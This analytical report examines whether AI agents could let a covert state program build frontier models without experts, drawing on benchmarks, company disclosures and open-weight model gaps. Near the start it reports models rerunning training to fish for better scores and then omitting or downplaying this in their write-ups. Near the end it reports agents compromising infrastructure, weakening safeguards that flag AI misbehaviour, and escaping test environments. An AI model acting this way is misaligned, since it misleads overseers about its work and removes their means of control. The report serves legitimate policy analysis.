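GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying methods it already knew. The figure rises to 35 percent if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's final write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted its own.

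Agents that already knew about SDPO also failed to match the published result. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, though its write-up did not mention the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. A covert program that planned to copy methods from the open literature could not yet rely on agents to turn each paper into working software.

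InnovationEval covers only one invention so far, SDPO, and its standard is high because SDPO is a success that somebody chose to publish. Nobody has measured how many human teams would find something as good with 3,000 hours of chip time, but many would probably fail.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents broader questions, the central ones from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips to write its own paper. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their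 own way, which may have made them harsher. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Engineering caused few of the problems. The agents repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of chip time. Only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents, needed a human fix. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

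The agents failed because of poor research taste. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas would work, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, when they should have started again with a better approach.

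### Why the results seem to clash

Opus 5.5 beats experts on TasteVal, while other strong models make almost no progress on InnovationEval. Most of the difference probably comes from what the two tests require. An agent working toward a set score can try something, check whether the score improves, and adjust. It can make a lot of progress by combining known techniques, and a model trained on much of the published literature has many to draw on.

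Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the final TasteVal submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Of the human experts' submissions, about 72 percent combined existing techniques, 20 percent followed a known recipe and 8 percent altered a known technique. TasteVal therefore cannot show whether agents are worse than experts at invention, because the experts did well without inventing anything. On InnovationEval, an agent had to find something better than an already strong method.

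The models were also different. InnovationEval's main results are for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which came out before Opus 5.5. Models may also be progressing from tuning existing solutions to inventing new ones. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post about a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the existing solution, whereas Fable introduced its own ideas.

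A covert program that only adapted existing models would mostly do work like TasteVal's tasks. A program that tried to go beyond the frontier would also need inventions, and it would find fewer of them in the literature if an agreement stopped most open research.

Neither test measures whether agents can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton 2026), a separate benchmark from Anthropic, comes closer. It tests whether models make the same choices as AI safety researchers when asked which of two research proposals is better. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77 percent of the time. Models agreed less often. The comparison may exaggerate the human lead, because the researchers could discuss and revise their ratings but the models could not. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed with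 one another barely more often than chance. If experts disagree this much about which projects are promising, a program would have trouble judging whether its agents had chosen well.

### Checking and interpreting results

A program with few experts would want agents to check each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a large experiment in which agents did this, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared server and reviewed each other's studies. Humans provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the agents' experiments trained or examined open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

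The agents were good at finding errors when they could run the code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose editor was also an agent. The editor read the code behind three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious flaw in each. One program looked up the correct answers. Reviewing cost about $53 for 1,408 reviews. Agents that saw only the text were less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When a guest editor turned reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, about half of the 156 major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion.

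Agents found it harder to interpret results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent treated this as proof that no effect existed. Some agents mistook an infrastructure fault for a discovery. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a related weakness on TasteVal, where Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure how much its results varied by chance. The strongest human experts measured this first and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

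Ahmad and Schmidgall's team also compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers, all on continual learning, or how models can keep learning after their initial training. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. About 76 percent of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the best existing one, compared with 11 percent of the agents' studies.

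That comparison favors the humans, because major conferences had already rejected the weaker human papers and nobody had screened the agents' papers in the same way. The gap was much smaller in a blind comparison with 202 human preprints, which had not needed a conference's approval. The human papers scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, while the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigor. However, the judges were AI models that saw only the text.

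Many of the agents ran on the same few model families and shared blind spots. A covert program might have only one or two capable models, and its checking agents would then tend to miss the errors its other agents made. A human expert could provide a more independent check.

### Whether less skilled people gain most

The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps in skill comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support workers whose company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies to customers. Workers with the tool resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled improved by 34 percent, while the best workers gained almost nothing. Workers with two months of experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months of experience and no tool.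 The company introduced the tool in stages and did not assign it at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the effect.

The tool was trained on records of past conversations, and it seems to have passed on the habits of the best workers. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a leading company's internal experiment records. An agent can pass on only as much of this experience as it got from its training.

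The support workers could also do their job before they had the tool, only more slowly. A 34 percent gain means little for someone who has never diagnosed a failing training run and would not know where to start. The agent has to find the fault itself or guide that person through the search.

Programming is closer to the work of a covert program, but the main trials have studied experienced people. In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them about 20 percent. METR has since cited this trial as evidence that people with AI can do worse than people alone.

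METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the slowdown had probably disappeared. Developers from the first trial were about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 percent faster, though neither estimate ruled out a small slowdown. Both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back tasks where they expected it to help most. METR concluded that it had to redesign the experiment.

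Surveys give higher figures. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI available in early 2026, their median estimate was that it increased their productivity by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Such estimates deserve caution, because the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

The developers' small gains fit the pattern in customer support, where the most experienced workers also gained the least. Neither developer trial included novices, so the results can't show whether a novice with AI would catch up. Both trials also predate the agents that now do well on TasteVal.

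### Learning with AI help

Past weapons programs often made up for missing experts by letting people learn on the job. AI assistance could weaken that learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomized study of 52 mostly junior software engineers. The engineers coded with a programming library that was new to them, half of them using an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Those with AI scored 50 percent on average, and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers with AI finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

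Engineers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score well, while those who handed the coding over to it tended to score badly. A covert program in a hurry would have reason to hand over as much as possible. It might then get working software quickly but end up with staff who could not tell when an agent had made a mistake.

The quiz came straight after a short exercise, so the study cannot show what happens over months of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence of lasting learning in customer support. When the AI tool broke down, workers who had used it for some time still did better than they had before it arrived. They had seen the tool's good suggestions but had still written to customers themselves. Staff who only approve an agent's finished work would get less practice.

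### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have compared novices using agents with expert machine-learning engineers. METR says an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be very informative but difficult to organize. TasteVal already has much of what such a trial would need, including unpublished tasks, fixed budgets and a way to compare results with those of experts.

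The novices should resemble people whom a covert program could hire without attracting attention, such as competent programmers who have taken a course in machine learning but never trained a large model. The experts should have worked on frontier models. Within each group, the organizers would randomly choose who could use agents. All participants would have the same amount of chip time.

| Group | What its results would show |
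|---|---|
| Agents alone | Whether agents can do the job without people (replacement) |
| Novices alone | How much novices can do without help |
| Novices with agents | Whether agents bring novices up to the level of experts working alone (lifting), and whether the novices add anything to what agents do by themselves |
| Experts alone | The standard for the other groups |
| Experts with agents | How much an expert is still worth once everybody has agents; varying the size of the teams would test stretching |

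Some tasks should have a clear score, as on TasteVal, and some should require participants to work out how to measure progress. Others should test for the weaknesses that earlier studies found. For example, the organizers could plant a fault in a training run and see who diagnoses it, or give participants an agent's report with an inflated result and see who notices. The trial should last several weeks, since short tasks favor agents and leave people little time to learn.

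The trial would involve 96 runs, with 24 people in each of the four human groups and one run per person. An expert's run on TasteVal cost $9,123, so 96 runs at that price would cost about $880,000. Novices would cost less, and runs that lasted weeks would cost much more. The organizers should spend any extra money on more tasks before recruiting more people, because most of the uncertainty in TasteVal comes from differences between tasks.

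Even if novices with agents matched experts working alone, experts with agents might still be far ahead of both. This gap would seriously handicap a state racing a rival that had experts, but not necessarily one that only wanted to reach a level of capability the agreement prohibits.

The organizers would also have to repeat the trial as agents improve. Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished writing up InnovationEval.

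## What AI companies report about automating their own research

Companies that run frontier AI programs have better data on automated research than benchmarks provide. No benchmark reproduces such a program, where hundreds of people share thousands of chips and one mistake can spoil weeks of work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their own research is done by AI agents, and a startup reported that a single researcher had trained a large model with agents writing nearly all the code.

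These reports are the best evidence so far that agents can let experts get more done in real frontier work. They are much weaker evidence that agents can replace experts or help less skilled people perform at an expert level, because experts chose the tasks and caught the mistakes.

### OpenAI's September report

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

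By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running and counted every eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this makes 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday. One researcher could reach that figure by running four agents at once for a little over six hours.

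OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, but Fortune (2026) described the result as more than three days of research output for each human workday. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that runs all night and finds an improvement.

OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeed, using an AI classifier to judge from records of researchers' sessions whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with an unclear outcome. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

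That count treats all interventions alike. An ordinary engineer could tell an agent where to find a file, but it might take an expert to notice that the agent was measuring the wrong thing.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, including notable increases in technical help and monitoring. A plan takes fewer words than a program, so this measure probably understates how much the agents contribute to planning.

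### OpenAI's November report

OpenAI published a second report in November that estimated how often agents finish tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so the new percentages may not match those in the September report. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents. The success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same if researchers learned to assign the tasks that agents do well, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers assigned more ambitious tasks.

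The averages hide large differences between jobs. From tasks between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing model-serving code. A company can give the serving code to its specialists, but a covert program without such specialists would be limited by whatever its agents did worst.

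Benchmarks may overstate how well AI can do this kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares companies' internal data with estimates of METR's time horizon for models of similar ability. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's data imply and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the estimates, which are extrapolated from models' scores on other benchmarks. But real research tasks also depend on unwritten knowledge about a company's code and goals, which METR's tasks mostly don't require.

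The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. In mid-August the median was a little over $600. OpenAI calculated these values from the list prices that outside customers pay, not its own costs, and it counts everybody in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that the value of researchers' use has recently grown at about that pace, partly because researchers have switched to more expensive models.

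Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year for each researcher. A covert program working the same way would have to supply that much AI labor from its own chips.

The November report includes a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its headcount. By the headcount answer, 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, so agents stretch each person by a factor of about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, though, and the researchers may have imagined losing their least useful colleagues first.

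### Anthropic's account

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

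Anthropic also had Claude judge whether agents had succeeded at employees' tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 46 percent because the companies sort tasks differently and use different judges.

One of Anthropic's examples suggests that AI might help less experienced staff do expert work. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little other information. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure option causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. A less experienced engineer could perhaps have made the same request. But this is a single success that Anthropic chose to publish, and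 its engineers were there to take over if Claude had failed.

In research, agents did best when people had set the goal. In one project, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

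Favaro and Clark also tested research judgment. They collected 129 moments from real research sessions when an Anthropic researcher had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, 64 percent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

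These two results matter for lifting because a novice makes more bad choices than an Anthropic researcher, so an agent's suggestion would more often be an improvement. The novice might then do best to follow the agent almost every time. That would bring the project up to the agent's level of judgment, which on this evidence is still well below an expert's best.

### More code than progress

Gains are smaller on measures further removed from writing code. At Anthropic, code per engineer rose eightfold. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output, and Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat lower.

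METR's outside assessment of Anthropic, published in November, gives a still lower figure for progress itself. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes it, AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

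OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The number of experiments grew far less. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), the forum user Grendel1209 reads the charts in the November report as showing that code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Grendel1209 argues that this counts against METR's estimate for Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are almost as good and should have produced a similar speedup. But researchers with better tools might run larger or better-chosen experiments rather than more experiments.

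Growth in computing power makes all these figures harder to interpret. OpenAI says its available compute has grown significantly since 2025, so its researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents. A covert program could not count on such growth. If chips now limit the number of experiments at OpenAI, agents would achieve less in a program with few chips.

People who check the agents' work can also become a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that this has already happened with code review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found the same problem more widely. Agents made programmers more productive, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so firms' software output rose by less than programmers' productivity.

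Favaro and Clark relate this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents accelerate and s is how many times faster they make it. If p were 80 percent and s were 10, experts would get through about 3.6 times as much work. Even if agents did that 80 percent instantly, experts would get through only five times as much, so a program that used to need 50 experts would still need 10. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the work that agents don't accelerate limits how small a program can stay.

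### Which jobs agents do

The companies' figures cover most of the jobs in a frontier program.

| Job | Who does it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watching runs | Agents do most of the monitoring | 79 percent unaided success at OpenAI |
| Building training software | Agents write most of the code and people review it | Claude wrote over 80 percent of merged code at Anthropic |
| Designing experiments | Agents, under supervision, once people have set the goal | Agents designed every experiment in Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models |
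| Evaluation | Agents run tests under supervision, and people decide what to measure | People wrote the scoring rules for the same project |
| Serving models | People still do much of it, with agents' help | 25 percent unaided success at OpenAI |
| Setting direction | People | Planning was a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI |

The entries for experiments and evaluation are less certain than those for coding and monitoring because they are based on one project with an unusually clear score. The first row leaves out physical work, such as replacing failed chips. The table may soon be out of date, since OpenAI's agents nearly tripled their unaided success on four-to-eight-hour tasks in seven months.

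### One researcher and a large model

Small teams that train models with agents come closest to a natural experiment on how much a shortage of experts limits AI development. The most striking case is Mirendil, an American startup that sells tools for automating AI research. In October it announced Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 and 500 billion parameters. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports the company's claim that one researcher built the model in three and a half months for less than $10 million in computing costs. The company says agents wrote over 99 percent of the code and did much of the experimentation and debugging, while the researcher decided what to try and judged the results.

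A project like this normally takes at least dozens of people, and large companies often assign hundreds, according to 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026). 杨 (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* that Mirendil's project started from an empty code repository, used general-purpose programming libraries and public data, and did not use distillation. A covert program could make the job easier by taking shortcuts Mirendil avoided, such as starting from existing code or using distillation.

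Mirendil-Base seems to be good at predicting code. It scored 0.222, where lower is better, on seven collections of code published after its training. Three well-known large models scored between 0.242 and 0.247, and only Kimi-K3, at 0.193, did better than Mirendil-Base. But Mirendil ran the tests itself, and two of the rival models had been through post-training, which can worsen this kind of score. Predicting code is also different from completing programming tasks, and Mirendil had only begun the post-training that would turn its model into a useful assistant.

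If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its top speed, the project's $10 million would buy about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the money went on smaller experiments, but one researcher with agents could probably direct a training run above the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. At that price, the whole project would have used about 1,600 chips for three and a half months. That is a hundred times the number anyone could keep unmonitored under the draft, but far fewer than the 10,000 that a state might be able to hide.

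Mirendil's team is experienced in AI research. EconoTimes does not name the researcher, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) describes the team. Chief executive Behnam Neyshabur was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and then co-led a team at Anthropic that aimed to build an AI scientist. Co-founder Harsh Mehta started an effort at Anthropic to automate AI research. A third member worked at xAI on the Grok model and the infrastructure for running agents, and a fourth was a student researcher at OpenAI. Even if the researcher worked alone, these colleagues were presumably available to answer questions. Inspectors would closely watch people with such careers.

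Mirendil expects its approach to spread to people with less experience. According to 杨, the company argues that teams in fields such as chip design, robotics and medicine could one day train their own base models without being experts in model training. Mirendil-Base does not test whether AI can lift non-experts in this way. The 凤凰网 article concludes that the barrier to entry has not fallen much.

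### Cases with less expert supervision

Agents need less supervision when a computer can check their work. Resolution, an organization that researches AI alignment, used agents to translate a 1964 geometry theorem into Lean, a language in which software verifies each step of a proof. EconoTimes reports that the main stage took a week and produced about 600,000 lines, and that a researcher intervened at about 30 points. The researcher did not have to find invalid steps because Lean rejects them. AI training has no comparable check, and flawed code can run without an error message and produce a worse model.

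Hobbyists provide some evidence on lifting, but only at a tiny scale. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a language model on texts from before 1900, with AI writing part of the code. The project took about three months of daily work and cost around $80. The model has 340 million parameters, at least 290 times fewer than Mirendil-Base, and most of the work could run on ordinary rented hardware. Constantin still checked every function and spent a lot of time on data preparation methods that did not work. A project of this size also avoids the faults that appear when thousands of chips work together, which are among the hardest for a beginner to diagnose.

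### Company interests

All three companies benefit if people believe that agents can do research. Anthropic published its figures while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, as Fortune (2026) noted in June. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay on what businesses can gain from its products. Mirendil announced a $1 billion investment three weeks after it presented Mirendil-Base. It had already raised $200 million in June, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026).

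The companies did publish some unflattering results, such as the 25 percent success rate on serving code and the models' poor performance against researchers' strong choices. Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem than fabrication. METR warns that reports of AI contributions to research favor successes, which makes it hard to generalize from them. If ten other startups had tried to train a large model with one researcher and failed, they would have had little reason to announce it.

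### What the experts contributed

OpenAI's success rates apply to tasks that its researchers thought worth giving to an agent. Those researchers know roughly what agents can do, how to describe a task and what a good result looks like. Someone without that experience would probably choose less suitable tasks, describe them less well and so get a lower success rate from the same agent.

Catching mistakes may matter even more. Suppose a program gave its agents 100 two-to-four-hour tasks and they completed 46 correctly without help, the same rate as at OpenAI. An expert would spot and correct most of the other 54. A novice who noticed only half of the failures would accept 27 faulty results along with the 46 good ones, so more than a third of the accepted work would be wrong, and later experiments would build on those errors. The novice's detection rate is an assumption, since nobody has published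 a measured one.

Agents can also damage the program they work for. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on July 20 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while staff strengthened the defenses. In October it reported that two internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. California has since sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments. OpenAI has security staff to deal with such problems. In a covert program, an escaped agent could also expose the program.

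For a state that already has some experts, the company figures are fairly direct evidence of what agents could add. Companies could provide evidence about states without experts by recording who intervenes in agents' work and why. Because they employ both new graduates and senior researchers, they could also compare how often agents succeed for each group on similar tasks. Similar rates would be the first good evidence from inside a frontier program that agents can raise the performance of people with little experience.

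## Which AI agents a cheating state could obtain

OpenAI and Anthropic can use their own best models for any research they like. A covert program would need agents that it could use for forbidden work without a supplier noticing or cutting it off. At present such agents would not be much weaker, because the best models that anyone can download are three to eight months behind the best models on sale, depending on how one measures the gap.

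A state could get agents in six ways and could combine several of them.

| Source | Quality | Dependence on a supplier | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial access | The best models on sale | Complete, since the supplier can end access at any time | The supplier, which handles every request |
| Open-weight models | Three to eight months behind the best on sale | None after the download | Hardly anyone, unless they find the chips |
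| The state's own lawful models | At or near the frontier in the United States and China, much weaker or absent elsewhere | On a domestic company that the state can compel | The company's staff |
| Copies kept from before an agreement | As good as the best model whose parameters the state held on that day | None | The few people who know of the copy |
| Stolen weights (a closed model's parameters) | Up to the level of models that companies have not released | None after the theft | The victim, if it discovers the theft |
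| Secret post-training of any of these | Better than the original at the chosen tasks | None, but it takes experts and chips | Anyone watching those experts and chips |

### Buying access

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the model on computers that it or its cloud provider controls. Customers send requests to those computers and receive answers, so the company can inspect the requests, keep records and close accounts, and its government could order it to do all three. A covert program that depended on a foreign company's model would reveal details of its work to that company through its requests.

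Restrictions by nationality have not kept large buyers out. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies from using its models, but Microsoft has the right to sell them through its Azure cloud service and does not apply the same restrictions. In June, *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models. In November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that the two companies were in advanced talks for ByteDance to spend roughly $500 million more. American lawmakers then asked Microsoft for a briefing, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026).

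The median OpenAI researcher's use in October was worth about $600,000 a year at list prices, so $1 billion would pay for that much use by about 1,700 researchers. ByteDance probably uses much of what it buys in its products, and there is no sign that it tried to hide the purchases. Still, journalists learned of the new deal while the companies were negotiating it, which shows how visible a buyer of this size is.

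### How far behind open-weight models are

A state that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without the developer, who cannot see how the state uses it or shut it off. If the state ran the model on declared chips, any monitoring of AI use that the agreement required might still cover it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) have also measured this gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for cybersecurity.

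| Measured by | What they compared | Date in 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a suite of benchmarks | April | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models, on an index of overall capability | January to May | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | The length of task that models can finish, from METR's data | September | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity | October | 6–7 months |
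| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index of overall capability | December | 93 days |

The most recent figure is a lag of 93 days on December 3. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and its score matched that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. The lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because time passed. By December 3, the leading closed model was the newer Fable 5.2. The lag will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so measuring it on release day makes open-weight models look closer to the closed ones than they usually are.

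The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In spring CAISI found a gap twice as long as Epoch AI's average. CAISI tested a single model on benchmarks it selected, whereas Epoch AI averaged the gap over several months, using the best open-weight model at each point. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble well-known benchmarks. This would make a model look better than it is at unfamiliar work, and a covert program would give its agents plenty of that.

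An average can hide a large weakness in one skill. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure when Moonshot published it. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined the model's skill at cyberattacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent overall in that test, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Cyberattacks differ from AI research, but both involve long stretches of trial and error with code. A program that relied on one open-weight model would be limited by that model's weakest skills.

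The small gap also depends on Chinese companies publishing their best models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, other states would have to use agents about three months older.

### What the gap means for research work

Mozilla's figure comes closest to measuring the jobs in a covert program, because METR's tasks include software engineering and machine learning. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then gives:

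closed horizon / open horizon = 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model has a 50% chance of finishing a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model has the same chance of finishing a task of about 7 hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours.

Estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would catch up with closed models in about 11 months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the gap on its own index widened slightly between October 2025 and May. Both trends are based on few models, so neither is a good basis for a forecast.

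A lag of a few months matters more for research taste, which seems to be improving faster. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best human expert, and the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Suppose open-weight models follow the same path L months behind:

multiplier = 2.3 / 2^(L/3)

With a three-month lag, the open-weight model's multiplier would be 1.15, slightly better than the best expert's. With an eight-month lag, it would be 0.36, and the model would need nearly three times as much chip time as the expert. Published estimates of the lag vary too widely to settle whether a downloaded agent can match a specialist at choosing experiments. The formula also assumes that open-weight developers have put as much work into research skills as Anthropic has, which may not be true.

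The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is probably no better at inventing and reproducing methods than the closed models that have already failed at such work. Its overall score is about the same as that of Fable 5.1, which gave up on implementing a published training method in Epoch AI's test.

A downloaded model also comes without the full recipe for its training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found the recipe in none of them.

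### A state's own models

The United States and China could ask their own companies for models, including unreleased ones, so they would not need to download any from abroad. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the published scores earlier with private models. If so, the measured gaps would not show what either state could get.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July, imagines how China might treat a home-grown model with dangerous hacking skills. In one of its three scenarios, the government takes the full model for its own use and lets the company release only a weakened version. Four ChinaTalk writers put the probability of that outcome at 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent over the next few years or less. These are guesses about a hypothetical model. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, which suggests that China had not closed off its best models by then.

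Irene Zhang, who gave the highest estimate, argues that a state could hide a frontier model more easily than the mines and factories it has hidden in the past. Outsiders do not know how much computing power China has or what its data centers are doing. Zhang thinks staffing is the likelier obstacle, because China's star researchers are a small group who all know one another, and many have worked abroad. In Zhang's scenario, the state absorbs part of an existing company because building a secret laboratory from scratch would be too hard. The shortage of talent would then affect both how the state got its model and what it could do with it.

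Most countries have no company that could supply a frontier model. For them, "the state's own lawful models" would in practice mean open-weight models that a local firm had adapted.

### Stolen weights and stolen know-how

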